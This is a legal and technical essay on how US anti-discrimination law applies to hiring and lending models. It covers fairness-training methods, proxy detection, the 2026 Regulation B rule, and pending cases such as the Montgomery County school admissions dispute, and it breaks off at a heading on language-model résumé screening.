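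Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, argue that discrimination is direct when someone treats a person adversely and regards that person's protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. It is indirect when someone acts in a way that disproportionately disadvantages the person's group. They reject two usual ways of distinguishing the two, by whether the discrimination was intentional and by whether the rule mentions a protected characteristic.

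This account easily covers the bigoted company, and probably the Finnish lender, whose scoring counted being male against an applicant. But it fits *James* badly. The council charged Mr James because he had not reached pension age, and it is hard to believe that anyone there saw his being a man as a reason to charge him. Applied strictly, the account would seem to make his case one of indirect discrimination, where the council could have argued that its wish to help pensioners justified the charge.

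Adopting Campbell and Smith's account would also bring back a question about the decision-maker's state of mind, though a less demanding one than in *Feeney*, because someone can regard a characteristic as a reason without wanting to harm anybody. A company that writes a penalty for women into its software regards sex as a reason, but a company that buys a model with the same penalty hidden among millions of learned weights may have no view about sex. The model itself doesn't regard anything as a reason in the ordinary sense. A court would therefore have to decide whether a negative weight can take the place of an attitude. Under *James*, it could skip that step and ask whether the applicant would have got the interview if she had been a man.

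## Correcting a model for group disparities: when the remedy may be intentional discrimination

Suppose the vendor of the warehouse software finds that women score lower than men and decides to fix the gap. Its engineers write a memo setting a target, then retrain the model until it meets that target. A rival vendor never compares men's and women's scores and sells a model that marks women down as heavily as the first vendor's old one did.

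Under *Feeney*, the rival has no discriminatory purpose, because it doesn't know there is a gap. The first vendor has put in writing that it changed its model because of how the scores affected each sex. Title VII protects men as well as women, so a man who would have got an interview under the old model could sue, and he would have written evidence of purpose, which Derek Mobley lacked.

### Ways to close a gap

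The simplest correction is a different cut-off for each group. In the earlier example, 120 of 200 men (60%) and 60 of 150 women (40%) scored above 60. If another 30 women scored between 52 and 60, a cut-off of 52 for women would make the rates equal. No man loses an interview if the employer holds 30 extra. If it only has time for the original 180, it would have to interview about 103 men and 77 women to make the rates equal, so 17 men would lose their interviews.

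Separate cut-offs require the employer to know each applicant's sex and to use it openly. To avoid that, computer scientists developed what Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call disparate learning processes. The training procedure uses the protected characteristic, but the finished model never receives it. One version adds a penalty to the training objective:

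prediction error + λ × (men's average score − women's average score)²

A larger λ lets the training procedure give up more accuracy to bring the averages together. Another version, called massaging, instead edits the records before training the model. It relabels some rejected women with good predicted chances of being hired as hired, and some hired men with poor chances as rejected.

Lipton and colleagues argue that hiding the characteristic at decision time achieves less than it seems to. If other features fully reveal an applicant's sex, the model will treat men and women differently through those features. If they only partly reveal it, the model will also discriminate among women and among men.

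The warehouse shows how this can happen. Suppose that 33 of the 90 rejected women and 4 of the 80 rejected men once worked in a clothes shop, which has nothing to do with supervising a warehouse. A model trained with the penalty could give shop work enough points to lift all 37 over the cut-off:

- women: (60 + 33) / 150 = 62%
- men: (120 + 4) / 200 = 62%

The gap is gone, and the model has no column for sex. But the other 57 rejected women gain nothing, even if some of them would make better supervisors than the 33. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) gives an academic example. Such a model favors people in sub-fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over people in machine learning. A woman in machine learning would be worse off because she chose a field with few women.

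Lipton and colleagues also proved that, for any given limit on the gap in selection rates, the most accurate classifier uses separate thresholds for the groups, so the openly sex-based method loses the least accuracy.

### What fairness training does inside a network

The clothes shop example is invented, and a real network might have closed the gap in some other way, such as by ignoring everything connected with sex. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, looked inside trained networks to find out. They used celebrity photos with labels such as "smiling", "young", "male" and "attractive". They trained a standard image-recognition network to predict one label while treating another as the protected characteristic, and repeated this for 72 pairs of labels with twelve strengths of the fairness penalty.

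Such a network turns a photo into a long list of numbers, and its last step combines them into a score. The researchers froze each network and trained a simple formula to recover the protected characteristic from the list. In 71 of the 72 pairs, the formula tended to do better when the penalty had been stronger, and in 62 the relationship was statistically significant. When the network had learned to predict "attractive" with a penalty for differences between men and women, the penalty had made it separate the sexes more sharply, and the formula could identify a person's sex with up to 98% accuracy.

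The researchers then built a network that openly uses sex. It has two outputs, or "heads", that work from the same list of numbers. One predicts the label and the other predicts the person's sex. Adding a multiple of the second output to the first raises or lowers everyone's score according to their predicted sex. Because both outputs are weighted sums of the same numbers, they can merge into one. With a list of only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, the merger might look like this:

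- label: 3z₁ + z₂
- sex: 2z₂ − 0.5z₁
- label + 2 × sex: 2z₁ + 5z₂

A reader can't tell from the last formula that part of it estimates sex. The second output's weights form a concept direction, which is a direction in the network's internal activations that tracks a concept. Researchers have since looked for such directions for race and gender in language models.

The merged network matched a fairness-trained network's attractiveness decisions about as closely as a second fairness-trained network did when trained from a different random start. Lohaus and colleagues then used the merged network to estimate how each person's result would have changed if the network had taken them for the other sex, replacing the person's estimated sex with the typical value for the other group. For the networks with the smallest gaps, this changed the result for up to 30% of people, while retraining from a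 different random start changed about 7%. With massaging, the figure reached 35%. In a test on smiling, where the penalty had cut the gap only from 15 percentage points to 10, few results changed, and the researchers could not tell whether the network relied on sex.

In Tschantz's terms, the first experiment measures proxy capacity and the second measures proxy use. But the second experiment was done on the imitation, and the vendor's expert could object that two networks may agree on most faces for different reasons. Faces also reveal sex far more plainly than most résumés do. Lohaus and colleagues claim only that some methods rely on sex in some datasets. They did not test methods that try to remove group information from the internal numbers altogether. They expect those methods to give different results and lose more accuracy.

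Lohaus and colleagues start their legal argument with the merged network, which adds points for predicted sex. They regard this as disparate treatment, even though software inferred the sex from a photo. Courts often infer disparate treatment when an employer has treated similar people differently. Lohaus and colleagues conclude that if a fairness-trained network makes nearly the same decisions as the merged one, a court should treat both alike.

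One of the cases they rely on, *Hunt v. Cromartie* (1999), supports them less than they suggest. They say the challengers showed that North Carolina had used location as a proxy for race in drawing a voting district. But the Supreme Court held only that the legislature's motive was in dispute and needed a trial, and the state eventually won.

The argument from behavior is also broad enough to cover Amazon's résumé tool, which treated similar men and women differently although nobody seems to have wanted it to. A fairness-trained network is different because its developer wrote the two groups into the training objective. A court could find a purpose in the developer's code without having to find one in the network. The experiment matters mainly because it weakens the developer's best defense, that the finished model does not use sex.

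Lohaus and colleagues suggest another defense, that two people with the same uncorrected score may not be "similarly situated" if the score itself is biased. The vendor could argue that a woman who scores 55 on a model trained on the prejudiced manager's decisions is as capable as a man who scores 65. It would need evidence of how well people do the job, which the manager's records don't contain.

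### The ban on adjusting scores, *Ricci* and *Students for Fair Admissions*

Before 1991, public employment offices in the United States often reported job seekers' results on an aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group, a practice called race norming. Congress prohibited it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Employers may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, even to help a disadvantaged group. If a hiring model's score counts as the result of such a test, a cut-off of 52 for women and 60 for men would almost certainly be illegal. It is less clear whether the ban covers a single formula that incorporates the adjustment through training.

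The leading case on corrections for race is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams, and under the results it could not have promoted any Black candidates to the open positions. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. A group of firefighters who had done well, all but one of them white, then sued.

The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters, holding that the city had rejected the exam results because of the candidates' race, even though it did so to avoid a disparity. Title VII allows such a step only if the employer has "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The racial gap in the results was not enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related, or that it had refused an equally good alternative with a smaller gap.

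But the majority added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. By the time New Haven acted, particular people had studied for the exams and passed them. A vendor that checks for gaps between groups while developing a model is in a better position than an employer that discards a shortlist. Title VII seems to presuppose such checks, since an employer can hardly look for a less discriminatory alternative without comparing results by group.

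The exception in *Ricci* depends on disparate impact liability, so it narrows if that liability does. If courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's narrow view of disparate impact liability, an employer would rarely have a strong basis for fearing a lawsuit over effects alone, and so would have less justification for correcting its model.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, but universities may not use the essays to bring back the old system. The majority, quoting a case from 1867, wrote that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". The case did not involve employers or Title VII, but that line would help a lawyer attacking a disparate learning process, because the method is meant to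 do indirectly what separate cut-offs do directly. The decision did not settle whether an institution may choose a race-neutral criterion because of its racial effects.

### Which corrections scholars would allow

Legal scholars disagree about whether a correction that takes race into account is discrimination. Jason Bent thinks it usually is. As Lohaus and colleagues summarize his argument, a developer who combines racial data with a fairness constraint has expressed an intent to treat races differently, even if the data are used only in training. Bent also proposed comparing the model's decisions with and without the constraint, and treating each changed decision as evidence of different treatment. Lohaus and colleagues object that retraining the same network changes many decisions anyway, so a single changed decision proves little, and evidence of different treatment has to come from the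 whole population.

Bent nevertheless tried to defend such models as affirmative action, as did Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang. The Supreme Court has allowed some affirmative action. In 1987, for example, it let a California county count sex in a woman's favor when promoting her to a skilled job category in which no woman had worked. All three wrote before *Students for Fair Admissions*, which makes this defense much harder when race is involved.

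In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim argues that this debate should start with how a developer took race into account. Employers already collect racial data and try to recruit from a wider pool of applicants, and courts don't treat every such step as discrimination. Correcting unrepresentative data, or reconsidering what the model should predict, removes an unfair obstacle without preferring anyone by race, so it needs no special justification. Some other methods are probably illegal, and the law is unclear on the rest, including some uses of race when the model makes a prediction.

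Kim also denies that the uncorrected model is a neutral baseline. Its developers made many choices, and different choices would have produced an equally accurate model that ranked people differently. A man who lost his interview after the correction therefore can't assume that the old model gave him a right to it. The 7% of results that changed on retraining support her view. But the 30% that changed with a person's estimated sex suggest that the effect of a strong fairness penalty goes beyond a random choice among equally good models.

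Her argument is strongest when the correction improves what the model measures. If a hospital retrained its model to predict illness instead of spending, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, it could defend the change to a White patient without mentioning race, because illness is a better guide to who needs extra care. The vendor could not defend points for shop work in the same way.

Deborah Hellman goes further than many scholars in allowing the use of race at decision time. According to Lohaus and colleagues, she reasons that disparate treatment depends on intent, so using a protected characteristic can sometimes be acceptable. Suppose that a gap in employment predicts poor work for men but not for women, many of whose gaps come from maternity leave. A model given each applicant's sex can disregard gaps for women and still count them for men. It uses sex to interpret other evidence, without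 giving women points for being women. A judge might still ask, as the Court did in *Manhart*, whether a man with the same record would have received a different score, and in this example he would have.

Thomas Nachbar, in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, argues that rejecting an old model and adopting a new one are separate decisions that must meet different legal requirements. On this approach, the vendor could withdraw its model because it is biased, but it would not be free to adopt just any replacement that produces the right percentages. The distinction is more useful to a vendor that starts again with better data than to one that adds a fairness penalty, because with a penalty the racial or sexual balance of the results is part of what makes the new model acceptable.

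### The Montgomery County case

The next ruling on neutral criteria will come from a dispute over four selective middle school magnet programs in Montgomery County, Maryland. By 2013–14, almost half of the programs' students were Asian American. A consultant's report in 2016 criticized racial disparities in admissions, and the county began comparing applicants with pupils at schools with similar levels of poverty. It also considered whether an applicant already had enough high-performing classmates nearby. At one school, the Asian American share of offers fell from 45.6% over the three years before the change to 31.5% over the three years after, according to the Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

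The association, a group of parents, sued in 2020. During the pandemic the county replaced the system with a lottery for pupils who score at or above the 85th percentile on a standardized test. It still calculates percentiles separately for groups of schools with similar poverty levels, and Asian American pupils mostly attend schools with little poverty. By the parents' figures, a pupil from the least poor group of schools had to score at the 93rd percentile districtwide to enter the math and science lottery, while a pupil from the poorest group had to score at the 60th.

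The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) replies that the lottery never considers race and that the county adopted it because COVID-19 made an in-person exam impractical. Different officials had designed the earlier system. In the lottery's first year, the Asian American share of admitted students fell at two schools and rose at the other two.

A federal judge dismissed the case for two reasons. The parents had not plausibly alleged that the county adopted the lottery to discriminate, and they had not shown a disparate impact, because Asian Americans' share of admitted students was higher than their share of applicants. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit affirmed in February 2026 for the second reason, following its own 2023 ruling about a selective high school in Virginia.

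An invented example shows how much depends on that comparison. A city uses a model to choose 100 recruits from 1,000 applicants, 300 of whom are Asian American. The model picks 45 Asian Americans. An engineer then swaps one feature for another and writes in an email that the aim is to get fewer Asian recruits. The new model picks 32. Compared with the old model, Asian Americans have lost 13 places. Compared with their 30% share of the applicants, they are still selected at a slightly higher rate than average, so there is no disparate impact and the email doesn't matter.

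When the Court declined to review the Virginia ruling, Justice Alito dissented, joined by Justice Thomas, because he thought the ruling would let officials discriminate against any group that continued to outperform the others. *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students* (Somin, 2026) makes the same criticism (Somin's wife was one of the lawyers challenging the Virginia policy). The school board answers that the Fourth Circuit never adopted such a rigid rule and only found that a one-year drop in admissions was too weak as evidence.

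Other appeals courts use a different comparison. In a case about New York's selective high schools, the Second Circuit let a challenge proceed even though the number of Asian American students admitted had risen in some years. The allegation that the policy excluded some individuals because of race was enough. Judge Hardiman (2026) wrote a similar opinion for the Third Circuit in *Sargent v. School District of Philadelphia*. Philadelphia gave pupils from six zip codes preference in a lottery, and the Black and Latino share of those selected rose from 33.8% to 52%, according to Legal Newsline. The court held that a factfinder could conclude that the district had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

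According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the Third Circuit considered three things in deciding whether the zip codes were a proxy for race: who lived in them, whether the preference was decisive or marginal, and how closely it was connected with the district's stated racial goals. All three would count against the warehouse vendor's points for shop work. Of the 37 people who benefit, 33 are women. The points decide whether they get an interview, and the model awards those points only because its developer penalized the gap between men and women.

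### What the Supreme Court's answer would change

On October 19, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*. It has not yet heard argument. The parents' brief is due on December 10 and the school board's on January 19, 2027. The parents had asked whether challengers must show any disparate impact before a court considers evidence of intent. The Court accepted the narrower question of whether challengers of a neutral admissions policy must show that the targeted group as a whole suffered a disparate impact "relative to its share of the applicant pool". The Court could therefore reject this benchmark and still require some proof of harm, such as proof that particular applicants faced a higher bar.

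If the parents win at the Supreme Court, the city's rejected applicants could use the engineer's email as evidence, whatever the totals were. Any public body that picks features for their racial effect would then have to worry about its own records, including code with a fairness penalty. A ruling for the parents could revive their lawsuit, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), but they would still have to persuade a court that the county adopted the lottery for a racial purpose.

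It is also unclear which purposes count. An engineer who wants fewer Asian recruits plainly acts "because of" the harm to them, but one who wants more Black recruits might claim to act only "in spite of" the harm to other applicants. This distinction is weak when the number of places is fixed, since any place one group gains is lost by another. It is even weaker for a developer who uses the penalty described above, because lowering men's scores reduces the gap just as well as raising women's.

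If the school board wins, public bodies could choose neutral features for their racial effect with little risk of a constitutional claim, as long as no group's share of those selected fell below its share of the applicants. This would give developers room to correct a disparity, but it would also protect a hostile official. If Black applicants did unusually well on a city's hiring model, an official could look for features that reduced their share of those selected to exactly their share of the applicants, and the Black applicants could not challenge the change as unconstitutional.

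Either ruling would directly govern only public bodies, because the Equal Protection Clause does not bind private companies. A private employer could try to use the benchmark under Title VII, but that would be difficult because *Manhart* focuses on individuals, and interviewing other men does not help a man who was denied an interview because of his sex.

A developer's other reasons for a change will matter more if courts examine purpose more closely. The school board cites *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), in which the Supreme Court considered the government's decision to end Haitians' temporary protection from deportation. Officials had openly disparaged Haiti and its people. The Court still found that the challengers were unlikely to prove that race was a motivating factor, partly because there was "a strong, race-neutral explanation". A hospital that switches from predicting costs to predicting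 illness has such an explanation, but a vendor that rewards shop work only to narrow a gap does not. The rival vendor that never measured the gap needs no explanation, because it chose none of its features for their effect on women.

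## The 2026 US credit rule: the effects test removed, intentional proxies still banned

Until 2026, a US lender could be liable for a gap between its approval rates for men and women even if it had never compared them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, had included an "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact.

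The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22, removed the effects test. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for it. The official commentary allows neutral practices, except that lenders may not use neutral criteria that function as proxies for protected characteristics and are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of those characteristics. The rule's effective date was July 21, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

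The Bureau was following Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, in which President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

### The argument over the statute's wording

The Bureau's case rests on *Inclusive Communities* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The Court explained that an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions, not just to the actor's mindset, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and Title VII similarly covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. The credit statute only forbids lenders to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of the listed characteristics. When the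 Federal Reserve Board added the effects test in 1977, it relied on congressional reports, not on the words of the Act.

Opponents reply that "on the basis of" itself refers to effects, because the Supreme Court used the phrase in *Griggs*. This argument is weak, since the Court also used "because of" in that opinion without any apparent difference in meaning. Their stronger argument is that in 2015 the Court applied disparate impact to another section of the Fair Housing Act, on mortgage lending, which also has no phrase about effects. The Bureau answers that this section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if only intent mattered. The Bureau adds that the exemptions in the credit statute are different, because they protect practices such as asking about marital status, which could otherwise count as intentional discrimination. The Court explained its reading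 of the mortgage section so briefly that a judge could accept either side's argument.

The two sides also disagree about the Act's provision on punitive damages. It requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations aren't. The Bureau thinks the provision may distinguish only degrees of intent, and adds that "even reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behavior".

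Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Many warned that disparate impact is especially important for credit models built with AI, because it is hard to prove that anyone intended their results. The CFPB replied that neutral policies are still illegal if they are proxies or pretexts for discrimination. It also said that disparate impact might burden AI developers and users and so keep them from expanding access to credit, and that Congress had made the choice anyway. The CFPB's first reply doesn't address the commenters' concern about proxies that nobody intended.

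Two groups of plaintiffs have asked courts to strike down the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in Washington on May 27, argues that without disparate impact, data modelers are likely to "bake in" earlier discrimination. It also notes that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued in Massachusetts on October 29. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as ongoing that day.

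### A proxy that nobody chose

Suppose a lender has records on 10,000 past borrowers, 300 of whom came from the same country. Its loan officers used to charge those 300 more interest, so more of them defaulted. The lender trains a model to predict defaults. The data has no columns for national origin or the old interest rates, but it shows which money-transfer services borrowers use. One service specializes in transfers to that country. Fifty of the 300 use it, as do 50 other borrowers. The model learns to rate that service's customers as riskier.

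Assume that, among people of the same national origin, the service's customers default no more often than anyone else. Using the service then predicts default only because of where many of its customers come from, so it functions as a proxy. But the clause also requires intent. The engineers designed a training procedure that produced the penalty without anyone targeting immigrants. The lender applies the penalty whenever it scores an application, but only to avoid bad loans. On these facts, the lender is probably not liable.

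Now an analyst at the lender notices the penalty. The word "applied" matters here because a lender that keeps the penalty applies it to every new applicant, so its state of mind today counts as well as its state of mind when it launched the model. But if the analyst learned only that immigrants from this country get lower scores, keeping the model looks like acting "in spite of" the effect, which is not intent under *Feeney*.

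But suppose she retrained the model with a column for national origin and saw the penalty for the service disappear. The lender would then know that the penalty works only by picking out people from that country. If the lender kept the penalty because it improved predictions, it would be knowingly using national origin to predict default, much as the pension fund in *Manhart* used sex to predict lifespan. That should count as an intention under the clause, although the lender could reply that it never wanted anyone to be worse off because of national origin.

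Other parts of the rule would give the lender some support. Regulation B also bans statements that discourage people from applying, and the Bureau made lenders liable under that ban for what they know "or should know" a reasonable person would conclude. It could have used the same words for proxies but chose "intention". The commentary also says that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment", and places the risk of disparate treatment in the human discretion that may accompany a score. The Bureau kept this sentence from the earlier commentary but deleted the warning that came with it, that neutral factors in a scoring system could still fail the effects test.

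A borrower might quote the Bureau's remark about reckless disregard against a lender that suspected a proxy and chose not to check for it. But the remark was about punitive damages, and disregarding the law is not the same as intending to disadvantage a group.

So a lender that wants to avoid liability under the Act has little reason to investigate. If its scoring system uses age, the commentary requires it to recheck the system's accuracy regularly on its own data, but it has no similar duty to look for proxies. Some commenters asked the Bureau to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' demographics to check their own compliance. The Bureau declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Two plaintiffs in the Washington lawsuit, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis, and they said in May that they had already lost work because of the rule. They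 have a commercial interest in saying so, but one would expect the rule to reduce testing.

The clause covers "advantaging" as well as "disadvantaging", so a lender that added a feature because it raised immigrants' scores might also be applying a proxy with a forbidden intention. Deleting the money-transfer column would be safer, since there would be no criterion left to act as a proxy. The same rule stops for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programs aimed at underserved groups.

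### Sharma's test

A lender that wants to look for proxies has to decide how closely a feature must track a group before it counts as one. Lenders often sort features into "green and yellow and red lists", but regulators have given them no clear numbers. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a formula. Sharma works at Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

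The test looks for the value of a feature, or the range of values, where a group is most concentrated. It flags the feature if the group's share there reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is the strength of evidence required. It is the number of times more common the value must be among members of the group than among everyone else. With B = 19, the thresholds for a large and a small group are:

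- group of 50%: (19 × 0.5) / (0.5 + 19 × 0.5) = 0.95
- group of 3%: (19 × 0.03) / (0.97 + 19 × 0.03) = 0.37

A flat 95% threshold for both groups would be much harder for the small group to reach, because the value would have to be about 614 times as common among its members as among everyone else. In the invented example, people from the country make up 3% of borrowers but 50% of the money-transfer service's customers. The formula flags the service, which the flat threshold would miss.

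Sharma looks for the most revealing value because averages can hide it. In one experiment with artificial data on 10,000 people, the group made up 20% of all the people but 86% of those in one range of a feature. The ordinary correlation between the feature and the group was only 0.02. Sharma also ran the test on the census data that Weerts and colleagues used, and it flagged "husband" and "wife" as proxies for sex, and birth in China, India or Vietnam as a proxy for the category of Asians and Pacific Islanders. Mutual information, a common measure of association, had ranked birth in the United States above birth in any of those three countries.

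The result depends heavily on B, which Sharma leaves to the lender. In census data from California, the test flagged schooling as a proxy for people who gave their race as "some other race". They were 11.7% of the population but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma, just above the 28% threshold that Sharma calculated with B = 3. With B = 19, the threshold would have been about 72% and schooling would have passed. Sharma suggests that lenders choose B by looking at features they already accept, such as credit scores. This would give them a reference point but also build their existing judgments into the test.

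Lenders rarely know their applicants' race, so they usually estimate it from names and addresses. Errors in the estimates make proxies look weaker than they are. In one of Sharma's examples, a region where the group's true share is 95% appears to have a share of 86%, so a lender would have to lower the threshold to compensate. This correction fails when the feature under test was also used to make the estimate, as ZIP codes often are, which is a serious gap given the history of redlining. The test also checks one feature at a time, so it can miss features that reveal a group only in combination.

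Sharma would adjust a flagged feature's values instead of deleting the feature. For example, a lender might cap the length of an applicant's credit history so that it reveals less about age. Sharma trained software to find such adjustments and tested it on artificial data. For flagged features that predicted the outcome well, the adjusted versions kept between 68% and 90% of the accuracy that deleting them would have lost. The software uses group membership during training, and Sharma acknowledges that it is unsettled whether the law allows this. The software is designed to make a feature less revealing, not to produce a particular approval rate, so it should be easier to defend than a penalty on the gap between groups.

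Sharma's test measures proxy capacity, not proxy use, so it would flag the money-transfer service even if the model gave it no weight. Neither measure reveals anyone's intention, but the lender's response to the results might. A lender that flagged the service, confirmed that the model relied on it and then kept it without a good reason would create the kind of evidence the clause requires.

### Disparate impact as a search for hidden intent

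In its June 9, 2026 opinion on hiring, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that the Constitution requires a narrow reading of disparate impact under Title VII. It could not argue that the statute leaves out disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into the text in 1991. The Office reasoned that employers liable for unequal results alone will take race into account to avoid lawsuits, and that the government may not push them to do so. In its view, disparate impact is permissible only as a tool to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, a phrase from Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*. The Office relied heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

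It drew three limits from this:

- **Business necessity.** An employer only has to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Practices are illegal only if they have no plausible connection with the job.
- **Causation.** The worker must show that the particular practice caused the disparity, from the complaint onward.
- **Alternatives.** The worker must prove that another practice would work just as well, at no greater cost, with a smaller disparity. If it is reasonably debatable whether the alternative is as good, the employer wins.

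The opinion is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. It says courts should presume that practices such as aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are job related, although Duke Power lost that case over similar ones. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination in the case, because Duke Power's jobs were rigidly segregated and it introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Supreme Court ruled against the company without relying on any such intent.

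Two parts of the opinion are also in tension. An employer's refusal of an equally good alternative with a smaller racial disparity supports the inference that it wanted the disparity. Yet the Office also states that a neutral policy is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that switches to the alternative because of its smaller disparity seems to have that purpose. The Montgomery County case may clarify how the Constitution treats such choices by public bodies.

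Lawyers disagree about whom the opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* treats it as binding only on the EEOC, which requested it, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all federal agencies. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not end private or state-law claims.

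Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, presumably because an employer that relies on it can still lose in court. The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, has criticized it on workers' behalf and lists AI résumé reviews among the policies that keep qualified people out of jobs. The Justice Department, however, told businesses that they may use tests generally related to job performance without fear of violating Title VII merely because groups get different results.

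### Inferring purpose when a model decides

The Office's inference depends on ruling out other reasons. If a manager has two hiring tests that work equally well and cost the same, and he picks the one that excludes more women, the exclusion may be the only reason left. With a model, chance is another possible explanation, because training can produce any one of several equally accurate rules.

Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the inference. Suppose one company in 20 wants to keep women out, and 80% of those companies have a large, unexplained gap in their results. If managers write the hiring rules, only 10% of the other companies have such a gap. If the companies train models on old records, 60% of the others have one. The chance that a company with a gap is hostile is:

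- rules written by managers: (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30%
- trained models: (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 7%

The gap is the same size in both cases, but it is much weaker evidence of hostility when innocent companies often have one too.

People's decisions about the model are better evidence. Suppose someone offers each company a different model that is just as accurate, costs nothing extra and has a smaller gap. If 90% of the hostile companies refuse it and only 5% of the others do, a refusal raises the chance that a company with a trained model is hostile from 7% to 56%. This inference would be about the executives who refused, so a court would not have to decide whether software can have a purpose.

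Such alternatives may be easier to find for software than for human decisions, since developers can often train many models of similar accuracy. But to find one, a worker needs the company's data, which the plaintiffs in *Mobley* have struggled to get. She would also have to prove that her model was as good. If it were slightly less accurate, the company could argue that the loss mattered to its business, and the Office's third limit would favor the company whenever the point was debatable. A company that never looked for an alternative also has not refused one until somebody presents it. If the company then switches, the inference disappears, however long it used the old model.

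### What liability for effects remains

By December 2026, the position under the main federal statutes was as follows:

| Decision | Statute | Liability for effects |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, by race or sex | Title VII | Yes, mainly through private lawsuits |
| Hiring, by age | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Yes for employees; courts disagree about applicants |
| Housing and mortgages | Fair Housing Act | Yes |
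| Other credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Not under Regulation B; the Supreme Court has never decided |
| Federally funded programs | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | No, according to the Justice Department |

The Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded age discrimination from its argument because the Constitution treats age less strictly than race, so the argument does not cover Derek Mobley's age claim against Workday. Title VI bans race discrimination in programs that receive federal money, including hospitals. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that Title VI does not authorize disparate impact claims, and in December 2025 the Justice Department published a rule rescinding parts of its regulations to match that view. A patient who lost a place in a care program because software predicted her costs would have trouble using Title VI without evidence of intent.

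Credit is the least settled area. Two federal appeals courts have held that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, although one decision was later vacated on other grounds. Two other appeals courts have assumed that it does without deciding the question. The CFPB considers the courts' reasoning inadequate but acknowledges that courts have the final say on what a statute means. A borrower can still ask a judge to follow the older decisions, whatever happens to the lawsuits against the rule.

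Some state laws recognize disparate impact in lending, and California's employment law now figures in the Workday case. Several commenters told the Bureau that banks would have to keep checking for disparities because of these laws and the Fair Housing Act, so compliance departments might change little. A lender that uses the same model for mortgages and car loans still has good reason to measure how the model treats each group of mortgage applicants. If that testing reveals a proxy, the lender can no longer claim ignorance when it uses the same feature for car loans.

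## Language models that screen résumés: finding race and gender inside the network

A résumé is free text, so an employer can't check it for proxies one column at a time, as a lender can with its data. Some employers now give the whole text to a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, and ask whether to interview the person. The model's developer trained it first to predict the next word in a huge amount of text and then to follow instructions. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many smaller companies use such models without adapting them to hiring. If so, any bias in the screening can't come from training on old hiring records, as it may have at Amazon.

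Some developers publish the numbers that make up their language models, so anyone investigating discrimination can run these "open" models, record what happens inside them and change it. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using models they had first found to treat Black and White candidates differently.

### Gaps that appear when the prompt gets realistic

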